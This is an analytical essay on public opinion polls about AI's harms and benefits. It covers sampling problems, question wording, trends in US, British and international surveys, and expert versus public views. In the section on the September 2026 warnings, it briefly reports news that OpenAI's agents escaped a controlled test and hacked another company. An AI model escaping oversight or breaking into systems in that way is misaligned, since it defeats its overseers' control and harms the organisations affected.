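Many studies of opinion on AI have weaker samples than any of these. Dreksler and colleagues had information on sampling for 112 studies published up to 2023. Only 18% used probability samples, another 39% used quotas or adjustments to make an online sample more representative, and 43% did neither. Most of the studies in their database are academic, so these percentages matter to anyone who takes a ratio from a journal article and assumes that peer reviewers have checked the sample. They don't describe the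 polls that newspapers usually quote.

Even a sample with the right mix of ages and incomes can contain people who don't answer sincerely. In December 2023, a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the result almost certainly wrong. The Pew Research Center put the true figure for that age group closer to 3%, according to UnHerd.

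Opt-in panels pay people for each survey, so some respondents rush through as many as they can. Pew Research Center has found that these "bogus respondents" make rare opinions look more common than they are. SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* also describes bots that use AI to complete surveys, and a "positivity bias" in careless answers.

The effect of random answers on a harm ratio depends on the question's format. Suppose Gallup's figures are the true shares, with 39% choosing more harm, 9% more good and 52% equal amounts, but a tenth of the sample picks one of the three answers at random. The poll would show 38% for harm and 11% for good, and the ratio would fall from 4.3 to 3.4, much as it does when undecided people guess.

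A yes-or-no question about danger has the opposite problem. Nobody knows how many people said yes without reading Demand Progress's question, but if a tenth of the sample did, 59% of the sincere respondents would have said yes and 19% no, a ratio of 3.1 instead of the reported 3.7.

Opt-in poll results for young people need particular care. Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want to recruit those groups. In its 2023 benchmarking study, Pew Research Center found that errors for both groups were nearly twice as large as for the whole population. A high or low ratio among adults under 30 in an opt-in poll is therefore weak evidence until a probability sample confirms it.

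The experiments on rumours show how misleading subgroup results can be. Hill and Roberts originally reported that people with less education acquiesced most. In a correction, Hill and Roberts (2025) explain that they hadn't noticed that the survey company had coded missing education as −3105 for 14 people. Without those 14, people who claimed postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern on Lucid but not on Bovitz, where they could compare each person's stated education with the panel's records. They attribute the pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents.

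Pollsters try to remove such people, with limited success. Among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check, the pattern was weaker but still present. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tests three screening methods. One of them, matching respondents to official voter records, increased the error because it also removed genuine respondents.

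The margin of error doesn't cover any of this. Demand Progress reports a margin of 2.19 points for 2,000 respondents, which is the margin for an unweighted simple random sample of that size. The AI Policy Institute reports 2.4 points for 2,830 respondents in its January survey. That implies a design effect of 1.7, so the institute seems to have allowed for weighting.

### Checks to make before quoting a ratio

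1. Find the full question, including any definition or description that respondents read first. If the sponsor hasn't published it, don't quote the ratio.

2. Rewrite the question as the other side would have asked it. Replace weapons with cures, or "could be used" with "could help". If you would expect a very different result, the question measures agreement with an example more than opinion on AI.

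3. If respondents had to agree or disagree, look for the opposite statement. When the survey has both, report both and average them. When it has only one, give the share who agreed and leave out the ratio.

4. Compare the press release with the table of answers. Look for groups that combine different opinions, and for favourable results that the sponsor left out of its headline.

5. Find out where the respondents came from. "Nationally representative" may mean only that an opt-in sample matches the census on a few traits, and "randomly selected" means little unless the pollster names the list it selected from.

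6. Look for a second poll that used a different kind of sample. If the two disagree about which side is larger, as in 2023, report both and say which has the better sample.

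## Comparing ratios between years and countries

In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 24% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good for medical advances and 59% expected more good, a ratio of 0.4. In March 2026, its ratio for health care was 1.0. The increase may not mean that Americans lost confidence in medical AI, because the two questions had different subjects. "Medical advances" suggests new cures, while "health care" also covers insurance and paperwork. Even in 2025, 71% were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. Quinnipiac leaves this pair of results out of its table of trends.

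A change in the ratio is evidence of a change in opinion only if the pollster asked the same question, offered the same answers and used the same survey mode, such as telephone or web. The source of the sample should stay the same too. Changing any of these can move the ratio by more than opinion usually moves it in a year.

Headlines make the mistake easy. Someone who saw Gallup's 39% for "more harm than good" in May 2026, and then the 57% behind Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) in October, might conclude that pessimism had risen by 18 points. But the 57% comes from the poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, which left hardly anyone in the middle. Comparing the ratios, 4.3 for Gallup and 1.4 for the ABC poll, would instead suggest that pessimism had fallen sharply.

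### Where Quinnipiac's new pessimists came from

Quinnipiac has asked the same question about day-to-day life three times, always by telephone. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports the first two results, and Quinnipiac University published the third on 30 September 2026.

| Published | More harm | More good | No opinion | Harm ratio (optimists) | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
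| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% | 1.2 | 6 points |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% | 1.6 | 21 points |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% | 1.6 | 19 points |

The ratio rose by 40% between the first two polls. If both polls had a design effect of 1.6, the 95% interval for that rise runs from 14% to 71%, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a rise this large.

The simplest account of the rise is that 7 points of undecided people and 4 points of optimists became pessimists. The 7 points alone would have raised the ratio from 1.16 to 1.34 (51/38), and the 4 points alone to 1.41 (48/34). The smaller group of optimists has the larger effect because each optimist who switches adds to the numerator and reduces the denominator.

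But the same totals fit very different movements.

| Movement between April 2025 and March 2026 | Fewest people move | All new pessimists had been undecided | All new pessimists had been optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided to harm | 7 points | 11 points | 0 |
| Optimist to harm | 4 points | 0 | 11 points |
| Undecided to optimist | 0 | 0 | 7 points |
| Optimist to undecided | 0 | 4 points | 0 |

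Every column turns 44% expecting harm, 38% optimistic and 18% undecided into 55%, 34% and 11%. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so we can't tell from its figures which column is closest to the truth, and more interviews of the same kind wouldn't help. With the same design effect, the margin of error is 4.4 points for the change in optimists and 3.2 points for the change in the undecided. The undecided group almost certainly shrank, but the 4-point drop in optimists could be due to sampling error.

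A pollster has to interview the same people again to find out who changed their answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did so in 2026 with 1,241 adults, 93% of its spring sample. Between spring and summer, the share expecting a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points in the full samples (interval −7.2 to +2.4) and by 1.4 points among the people interviewed twice (interval −5.1 to +2.3). The second interval is about a quarter narrower because differences between the people in the two samples no longer add uncertainty.

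In the same interviews, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12.5 points among those interviewed twice. The survey could therefore detect a real shift over four months, and it found none in views of AI's overall impact. Panel results can also mislead, because a first interview may prompt people to pay more attention to AI, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay.

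### Gallup's fall and recovery

Gallup has asked its question about harm and good every year since 2023. The shares of optimists for the first three years come from its original report and from two later ones, *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025).

| Year | More harm | More good | Equal amounts | Harm ratio (optimists) | Net difference |
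|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 4.0 | 30 points |
| 2024 | 31% | 13% | 56% | 2.4 | 18 points |
| 2025 | 31% | 12% | 57% | 2.6 | 19 points |
| 2026 | 39% | 9% | 52% | 4.3 | 30 points |

The 2026 ratio of 4.3 is the highest in the series, but rounding makes it too uncertain to call a record. Before rounding, the ratio could have been as high as 4.3 in 2023 and as low as 4.1 in 2026. Slightly fewer people expected harm in 2026 than in 2023, and the ratio rose only because the share of optimists fell from 10% to 9%. The net difference, 30 points in both years, is the better summary.

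The national ratio was nearly the same in 2026 as in 2023, but young adults had gone from being less pessimistic than the country as a whole to being more pessimistic. According to Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who said AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If they are about a fifth of all adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from roughly 42% in 2023 to 37% in 2026.

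The national figure also did not show the start of this change. It stayed at 31% between 2024 and 2025, while the share among young adults rose by nine points. It helps to track the main age groups as well as the total, provided each group is large enough.

### Pew's longer series

Pew's question about whether people are more concerned or more excited goes back further than the others, though it does not measure expected harm. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives every result.

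| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Concerned ÷ excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 2.1 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 2.5 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 5.2 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 4.6 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 5.8 |

Roser summarises this as a rise from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one. Nearly all of the change happened between December 2022 and summer 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, the share of people who are more concerned has stayed within two percentage points of 52%. Both ratios are correct, but a reader who saw only those two would probably assume that concern grew steadily over five years.

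Pew changed the wording of its question once. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, which Roser mentions in a note. The December 2022 results, which used the new wording, are close to those for 2021, so the wording can't explain a jump that came months later. Pew also interviewed this panel entirely online until June 2024, then began interviewing some members by telephone. The figures just before and just after that change differ by one point on each side of the ratio. Small changes to a survey need not end a trend if the survey is repeated soon after each one.

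Pew's question about harm and good has a shorter history. The 2024 results come from Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Reed's *Americans See Lots of Reasons to Worry About AI, Pew Survey Finds* gives them as 17% positive and 35% negative, a ratio of 2.1. In February 2026 the shares were 16% and 40%, a ratio of 2.5. The two ratios don't quite form a trend, because the 2024 question was about AI's impact on the United States and the 2026 question was about its impact on society.

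A machine-written report gives a much larger fall in optimism, from 37% to 16%. The 16% matches Pew's result for February 2026, but Pew's figure for 2024 was 17%. The 37% may come from Pew's other question, on which 37% were more *concerned* than excited in 2021. If so, the report mistook a measure of pessimism for one of optimism. By Pew's figures, the share of optimists hardly changed, and the ratio rose because more people expected harm.

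Polls by Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University both show a rise in the ratio of people who expect AI to reduce jobs to those who expect it to increase them, but the rise is much larger in Quinnipiac's. Pew found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share expecting more stayed at 5%, so the ratio went from 13 to 14. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in less than a year, while the share expecting more fell from 13% to 7%, so the ratio went from 4.3 to 10. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by twice as many percentage points in Quinnipiac's poll as in Pew's, but Quinnipiac's ratio grew faster mainly because the share expecting more nearly halved.

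### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies called for slower development. News organisations were also reporting that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. If public expectations respond quickly to warnings from the industry, the ratio should have risen that month.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Sixty-nine percent had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and stronger safety standards, and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing.

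Yet Quinnipiac's ratio of harm to good hardly changed. The September ratio was 0.96 times the March ratio, with an interval from about 0.8 to 1.2, so it may still have risen moderately. But if the share of people expecting harm rose at all, it probably rose by no more than 3 points.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Reuters called this the highest level since polling on the question began in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the change is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance.

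There is also little sign that the ratio has changed. In September 11% saw a positive impact, which gives a ratio of 3.5. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) reports 35% negative and 10% positive for AI's impact on society today, which is also a ratio of 3.5. Reuters wrote that the other half of the September sample was unsure or didn't answer. It probably mistook mixed views for a lack of opinion, because Ipsos describes a majority of Americans as seeing a mixed impact.

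Both questions were poorly suited to detecting an effect of the warnings. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and someone can take a warning about human survival seriously without expecting AI to harm their daily life. Reuters/Ipsos asked about the impact AI was already having, whereas the warnings were mostly about the future. Quinnipiac also had no figure for the period between March and September. If concern fell over the summer and the warnings raised it again, the two figures might not show it. Annenberg's two surveys partly fill the gap, but both ended before September, so they can't measure the effect of the warnings.

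*Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. More people than before worried that AI was moving too fast, as one would expect after companies had called for a slowdown. But the expectations that worsened sharply were about the environment and school education, neither of which was the main subject of the September warnings. Young adults drove this rise in negative expectations. A change over the whole year can't be attributed to one month, especially when Gallup had already found young adults becoming more negative in May.

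YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* during the week of the warnings. The rise in worry described in its title is consistent with Quinnipiac's flat result, because people can become more worried while the balance of expected harm and good stays the same.

The evidence so far suggests that the warnings had little immediate effect on whether Americans expect more harm than good, though they may have affected how urgent the problem seems. Interviewing Annenberg's panel a third time and comparing people who had followed the news with people who hadn't would be a better test, but an imperfect one, since people who follow such news may already have been changing their minds. A split-sample experiment in which half the respondents read one of the warnings first would isolate its immediate effect, but not the effect of hearing similar warnings for weeks.

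### Britain

British opinion has also become more pessimistic. The Office for National Statistics' ratio of "more risks" to "more benefits" rose from 2.0 in 2023 to 2.9 in 2026.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* describes a King's College London survey with a lower ratio. Twenty-four percent thought AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed, which gives 1.6. That equals Quinnipiac's ratio for the United States, but it doesn't show that the two countries are equally pessimistic, because the British question was about humanity and the American one was about daily life. Counting everyone who disagreed as expecting harm can also overstate the British ratio, since a person who thinks AI will make no difference to humanity should disagree that it is positive. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, lowers the ratio by adding people to the 24% who agreed.

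The total combines very different answers from women and men. Among women, 18% thought AI was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed, a ratio of 2.4. If women made up half of the sample, about 30% of men agreed and 34% disagreed, a ratio of 1.1. This gap is wider than the gap between many pairs of polls, so a comparison between countries needs samples with the same balance of men and women. University students were more hopeful than the public as a whole, with 43% calling AI positive for humanity. A study that used students in one country and all adults in another would mostly measure the difference between students and the public.

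### Countries where optimists may outnumber pessimists

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, which covered 32 countries, they were more likely than people in most other countries to expect AI to worsen disinformation and the job market, and the most likely of all to expect it to harm their country's economy. Ipsos also found that people in Canada, Australia and Great Britain were more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere, but notes that not every country is pessimistic.

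The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asks whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people. In 2019, far more people in China expected help than harm, which puts the ratio well below one. But ChatGPT came out three years later, and American opinion changed a great deal soon after, so the 2019 result is a poor guide to Chinese opinion in 2026.

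A ratio below one in China or India may partly reflect who took the survey. For its Google surveys, for example, Ipsos interviews about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries (Ipsos, 2025; Ipsos, 2026). Nearly everyone in the United States is online, but in India the people who join an online panel are more likely than other adults to live in cities, be well educated and have money.

American data give an idea of how much respondents' incomes could matter. In Quinnipiac University's April 2025 poll, people with household incomes under $50,000 had a ratio of 2.3 (59% harm, 26% good), while those with incomes over $200,000 had a ratio of 0.5 (30% harm, 60% good). A poll that reached only the higher-income group would have placed the United States among the optimistic countries.

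Use of AI has a similar effect. Leaving out the 21% of adults who had not used AI in the past month, and weighting light and heavy users by their shares of the population, lowers Annenberg's summer ratio from 2.2 to about 1.7. The link between income and opinion may differ from country to country, so this evidence doesn't prove that villagers in India are more pessimistic than people in Mumbai. People who have never heard of AI also have no opinion to add to either side. Still, a low ratio from an online panel describes the people who are online, and the pollster should label it that way.

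### Undecided people, language and other differences

Two countries can have the same ratio even when many more people in one of them have no view. If 60% of people in one country expect harm, 20% expect good and 20% don't know, and the shares in another are 30%, 10% and 60%, both countries have a ratio of 3.0.

If the pollster doesn't offer "don't know" and everyone without a view guesses, the first country's ratio falls to 70/30, or 2.3, and the second's to 60/40, or 1.5. The country whose people know less about AI then looks more optimistic, although nobody in either country has changed their mind. The survey mode also affects the undecided share, so any table comparing countries should include both the mode and the undecided share.

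The effect of translation is harder to check. Ipsos found that people in English-speaking countries were more likely than others to say AI made them nervous. This could be due to shared media, similar economies, or the word "nervous" itself. If its translation suggests a stronger feeling, fewer people will say it applies to them. A word for "harm" may also suggest physical injury in one language and any kind of disadvantage in another.

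Pollsters often have a second translator turn the question back into the original language, which catches plain errors but not differences in tone. A better check is to randomly assign bilingual people to one version and compare their answers. A rougher check is possible in Canada. If French-speaking Canadians answer more like English-speaking Canadians than like people in France, language probably isn't the main cause of the difference between countries.

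People in some countries may also be more inclined to answer any question positively or negatively. Their answers to questions on other topics provide a rough check. Ipsos found that Americans, like much of the world's population, largely agree that they "cannot imagine life without technology", so their pessimism about AI is probably not just a general dislike of new technology or a habit of answering negatively. In a country where the government promotes AI and discourages criticism, some people may hesitate to tell a pollster that AI does harm. That would lower the ratio, and rewording the question would not fully solve the problem.

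Changes within each country are easier to compare across countries than levels are. If a translation makes "harm" sound milder, it does so every year, so much of its effect cancels out when one year's ratio is divided by another's. The set of countries can also change between years. Both rounds of the survey for Google covered 21 countries, but Ireland seems to have replaced the Netherlands between 2024 and 2025. That replacement could change the 21-country average even if opinion did not, so a comparison of the two rounds should use only the countries in both.

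## Why more people expect harm, and how strongly they hold the view

The harm ratio is usually above one in the United States, and differences in wording, answer options and samples don't explain why, although they do change its size. Negative views led in all five random-sample surveys that Roser compared, even though each asked a different question. Common explanations are that people have too little experience of AI, distrust the companies behind it, see alarming coverage, or give extra weight to bad outcomes. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it can show which people are pessimistic but not what made them pessimistic.

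### Experience of AI

In a March 2026 poll for *The Economist*, YouGov asked Americans about AI's effects on society and about their own use of it.

| Experience of AI | Share of adults | Negative | Positive | Harm ratio (optimists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22% | 26% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 51% | 14% | 3.6 |
| Have seen it used, but never used it | 17% | 62% | 4% | about 16 |
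| Have neither used it nor seen it used | 14% | 60% | 2% | about 30 |
| All adults | 100% | 47% | 16% | 2.9 |

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but Annenberg found the same link between using AI and being optimistic about it in a probability sample. Using AI may make people more optimistic, or optimists may be keener to try it. A third factor, such as having an office job, could also lead people both to use AI and to like it.

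Pessimism about AI grew as use spread, even though people who have used AI are less pessimistic than those who haven't. In the YouGov poll, about 43% of people who had used AI expected negative effects, compared with 61% of those who hadn't. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. If those new users had come to think like existing users, the negative share would have dropped by about 4 points (22% of the 18.6-point gap). Instead, the share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points between 2024 and 2026. Either something else outweighed the effect of experience, or much of the YouGov gap exists because enthusiasts started using AI first.

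Young adults fit this explanation least well. YouGov found that 73% of adults under 30 had used AI, compared with 52% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of adults under 30 told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good. That share had risen 11 points in a year, the largest rise of any age group. In October, ABC News reported that 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

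Young people who use AI may be more optimistic than young people who don't, while young people in general are more pessimistic than older people who use AI equally often. So using AI could reduce pessimism, but it can't be the main reason one age group is more pessimistic than another.

Fear for jobs doesn't explain the age gap either. Young people are more likely than average to say AI does more harm than good, but slightly less likely to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup found that 75% of adults under 30 expected this, compared with 79% of all adults and 84% of people aged 45 to 59. The share among adults under 30 had risen from 62% a year earlier, which may have contributed to their change of mood.

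Using AI also seems to affect people's expectations more than their worry. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. Perhaps regular use gives people benefits to weigh against their worries but doesn't remove the worries. Use is also a weaker sign of approval than it once was, since 31% of employed adults told Rutgers that their job requires them to use AI.

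### Distrust of the companies

Most people can't inspect an AI system, so they may judge it by the people who control it. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

Distrust doesn't always lead people to expect harm. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, so at least 21% of the sample distrusted the leaders without expecting more harm than good. Expecting harm may also cause distrust, because someone who already thinks AI is harmful has a reason to distrust the people selling it.

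Changes over time give this explanation mixed support. Among adults under 30, Gallup found that the share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, as pessimism in that group jumped. Among all adults, trust fell from 31% to 27%, but both trust and the share expecting harm were still higher than in 2024. Something other than falling trust must therefore explain why the public has become more pessimistic since 2024.

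Politics also affects trust in AI. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Donald Trump returned to the presidency during that period, and people may have been reacting to who seemed to be in charge of the technology. But overall confidence barely changed, so these opposite shifts can't explain why the country as a whole became more pessimistic.

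### News, films and new technology

News coverage of AI has varied in tone, according to studies reviewed in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). A 2017 analysis of three decades of *New York Times* articles found more optimism about AI than pessimism. A later study of newspaper headlines found that coverage increased and became more negative after the release of ChatGPT.

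That change fits the timing of the jump in concern that Pew measured between December 2022 and summer 2023. But millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months, and journalists may have been reporting a worry the public already had.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites research suggesting that media coverage influences opinion most when people have little personal experience of a technology. This could help explain why YouGov found so few optimists among people who had never used AI. It explains less well why young adults, who have plenty of experience with AI, have also become more negative.

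Kestin and Soares's survey at a Harvard talk on extinction gives some direct evidence that a message can change minds. People who knew least about the subject beforehand raised their estimates of the risk most (a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change). However, the study had no comparison group that missed the talk, and people who already knew the arguments may have started with high estimates and had less room to raise them.

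Films may also lead people to expect harm from AI. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She could not recall a feature film that portrayed smartphones as a similar threat.

Yam's comparison with the early internet is evidence against the idea that people are simply nervous about anything new. In a 1999 Pew poll, when about 40% of Americans were online, 62% liked having access to so much information, and she sees no sign of comparable anxiety about the internet's consequences. She calls the comparison "apples and oranges", partly because people chose to go online and knew when they were doing it. Many people don't know when they are dealing with AI, and workers can't opt out if their employer decides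 to replace them with it.

### Do people give more weight to bad outcomes?

Psychologists have often found that losses affect people more than gains of the same size. If people judged AI this way, someone who saw equal risks and benefits would oppose it.

Brauner and colleagues tested how people combine perceived risks and benefits into an overall judgment of AI. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 short scenarios, drawn at random from 71, for risk, benefit and overall value. One scenario was "AI creates many jobs". The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

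| | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 34.7 | −5.2 | −19.7 |
| Experts | 19.3 | 15.3 | −4.0 |

The researchers then fitted an equation to each group's ratings:

- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

For the public, a one-point increase in benefit affected overall value about twice as much as a one-point increase in risk. For experts, it had about three times the effect. So the public gave risk more weight relative to benefit than experts did, but both groups gave benefit more weight than risk.

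The equations also suggest that the public is more negative than the experts because it sees more risk and less benefit, and that differences in how the two groups weigh risk and benefit explain almost none of the gap. The experts' equation gives an overall value of −20 when applied to the public's average ratings, which is the same as the public's own value. Using the experts' ratings in the public's equation raises that value to about zero. Of the 20-point increase, 14 points come from the experts' higher benefit ratings and 6 from their lower risk ratings.

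All of this evidence is correlational, and people may decide first whether they like AI and then rate its risks and benefits to match. That seems more common among the public, whose ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 for the experts. The experts were a small group whom the researchers found through their own contacts and published email addresses.

### What experts expect

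In larger surveys, too, experts and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its dangers. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive impact on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
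| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The harm ratio for personal effects is 0.2 among the experts and 1.8 among the public. But the two groups are similarly worried about bias and false information, and more than half of each group fears that the government will regulate AI too little.

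*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 4,260 researchers in many countries. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in the 2023 ONS survey. Researchers and the public picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed far more on benefits. Thirty-six percent of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

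Experts are not a neutral standard, because they chose to work on AI and many earn their living from it. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, and Pew did not weight its expert sample because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact on the country. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still roughly three times the public's. Both surveys date from 2024, and AI has advanced so much since then that experts may have changed their minds in either direction.

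### Misinformed, or judging something else?

Some people in the industry think the public is pessimistic because it doesn't understand AI. A Rutgers survey did find evidence of poor understanding. Respondents judged whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate and scored 48% on average, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin.

But daily users scored only 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. If regular users are more optimistic but no better informed, knowledge can't explain the difference between them and everyone else. Studies also conflict on how knowledge relates to opinion. Brauner and colleagues cite studies in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. Ignorance can't easily explain the wide gap between male and female experts. A misinformed public would probably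 not choose the same three main harms as the researchers.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. People may understand the dangers fairly well but know little about the possible benefits, many of which are in laboratories and hospitals. This would fit the large gap on benefits. Testing it would require an experiment in which a random half of the sample learns about specific benefits before answering.

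The rival view is that experts and the public are judging different things. Experts may be thinking of what AI could do, while the public may be thinking of what employers and companies will do with it. Yam told Wiblin that many people fear AI will weaken creativity and relationships, and quoted a teacher who worried that children would never develop their own curiosity. Wiblin said the worry had not matched his own experience, because AI made him feel more engaged at work, but it made sense to him when he imagined his child growing up with a machine that could always do the task better.

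On personal effects, both groups could even be right. A machine-learning researcher may well gain from AI while an illustrator loses.

Different concerns can't fully explain the gap between experts and the public, though. Pew asked both groups whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country, and the public was much more likely to say yes. Since both were forecasting the same event, one group will turn out to be closer to the truth. The public isn't always more pessimistic in such forecasts. Sixty-two percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

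The evidence suggests that both views are partly right. Pessimists outnumber optimists more because few people expect AI to do much good for them or their country than because the public is unusually fearful. Distrust of AI companies probably adds to this, since a person can believe in the benefits and still doubt that they will be shared.

### How extreme the answers are

A harm ratio gives mild and strong pessimists equal weight. Some polls offer stronger and weaker answers on each side, so we can calculate a second ratio from the strongest answers alone.

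| Poll, 2026 | All negative ÷ all positive | Strongest answers only |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News, society | 57/42 = 1.4 | 17/2 = 8.5 |
| ABC News, you personally | 49/50 = 1.0 | 15/3 = 5.0 |
| Pew, society | 40/16 = 2.5 | 20/4 = 5.0 |
| YouGov, society | 47/16 = 2.9 | 14/3 = 4.7 |

In the ABC News poll, 30% of the people who called AI bad for society chose "extremely bad", while only 5% of those who called it good chose "extremely good". There are nearly as many optimists as pessimists, but the optimists are much less enthusiastic. Rounding alone could put the 8.5 ratio of "extremely bad" to "extremely good" answers anywhere from 6.6 to 11.7, but in every row of the table the strongest negative answer is more common than the strongest positive one.

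"Extremely bad" describes the size of the harm, not how firmly someone believes in it. A person can say "extremely bad" on a whim or be quite certain that AI is slightly bad.

### Why so few people make AI a priority

Believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to make people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a priority. In the poll that Jain discusses, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else.

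Part of the reason is how the question is asked. When people can name only two issues, someone who ranks AI third counts the same as someone who never thinks about it. Many more people express concern about AI when they can rate each issue separately. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 56% for gas prices and 44% for people being unable to find work.

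Rating has the opposite weakness, because people can say they are very concerned about everything. In the November elections, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other answers. Some of those who chose the economy may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI.

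Voting takes more effort than answering a survey, so it can better show how strongly people hold a view, but people can only vote on an issue if the candidates differ on it. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI. Data centres, a more local issue, featured in Ohio's Senate race. An exit poll there by CBS News (2026) found that voters who opposed having a data centre in their community backed the winning Democrat, Sherrod Brown. This is also only a correlation, since many of those voters may have preferred Brown anyway.

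### Why a cheap answer can still be sincere

Respondents face no consequences for telling a pollster that humanity will probably go extinct. Critics sometimes conclude that people who say this and then worry about grocery prices don't mean it.

However, an answer is sincere if it matches what the person thinks when asked, whatever they do afterwards. Someone who lives near a fault line can sincerely expect a major earthquake and have no plans to move. Similarly, a voter may expect extinction eventually but be more concerned about paying this week's rent. Continuing to use AI doesn't prove insincerity either, because one person who gives up chatbots loses the benefit without changing what happens to society.

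People have little reason to think hard about a survey answer that commits them to nothing. Some of the 27% had probably never considered the question and might answer differently next month. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how much ending *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it. If he is right, the low priority voters give AI risk now is a poor predictor of the priority they would give it after a crisis.

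### Which dangers move people

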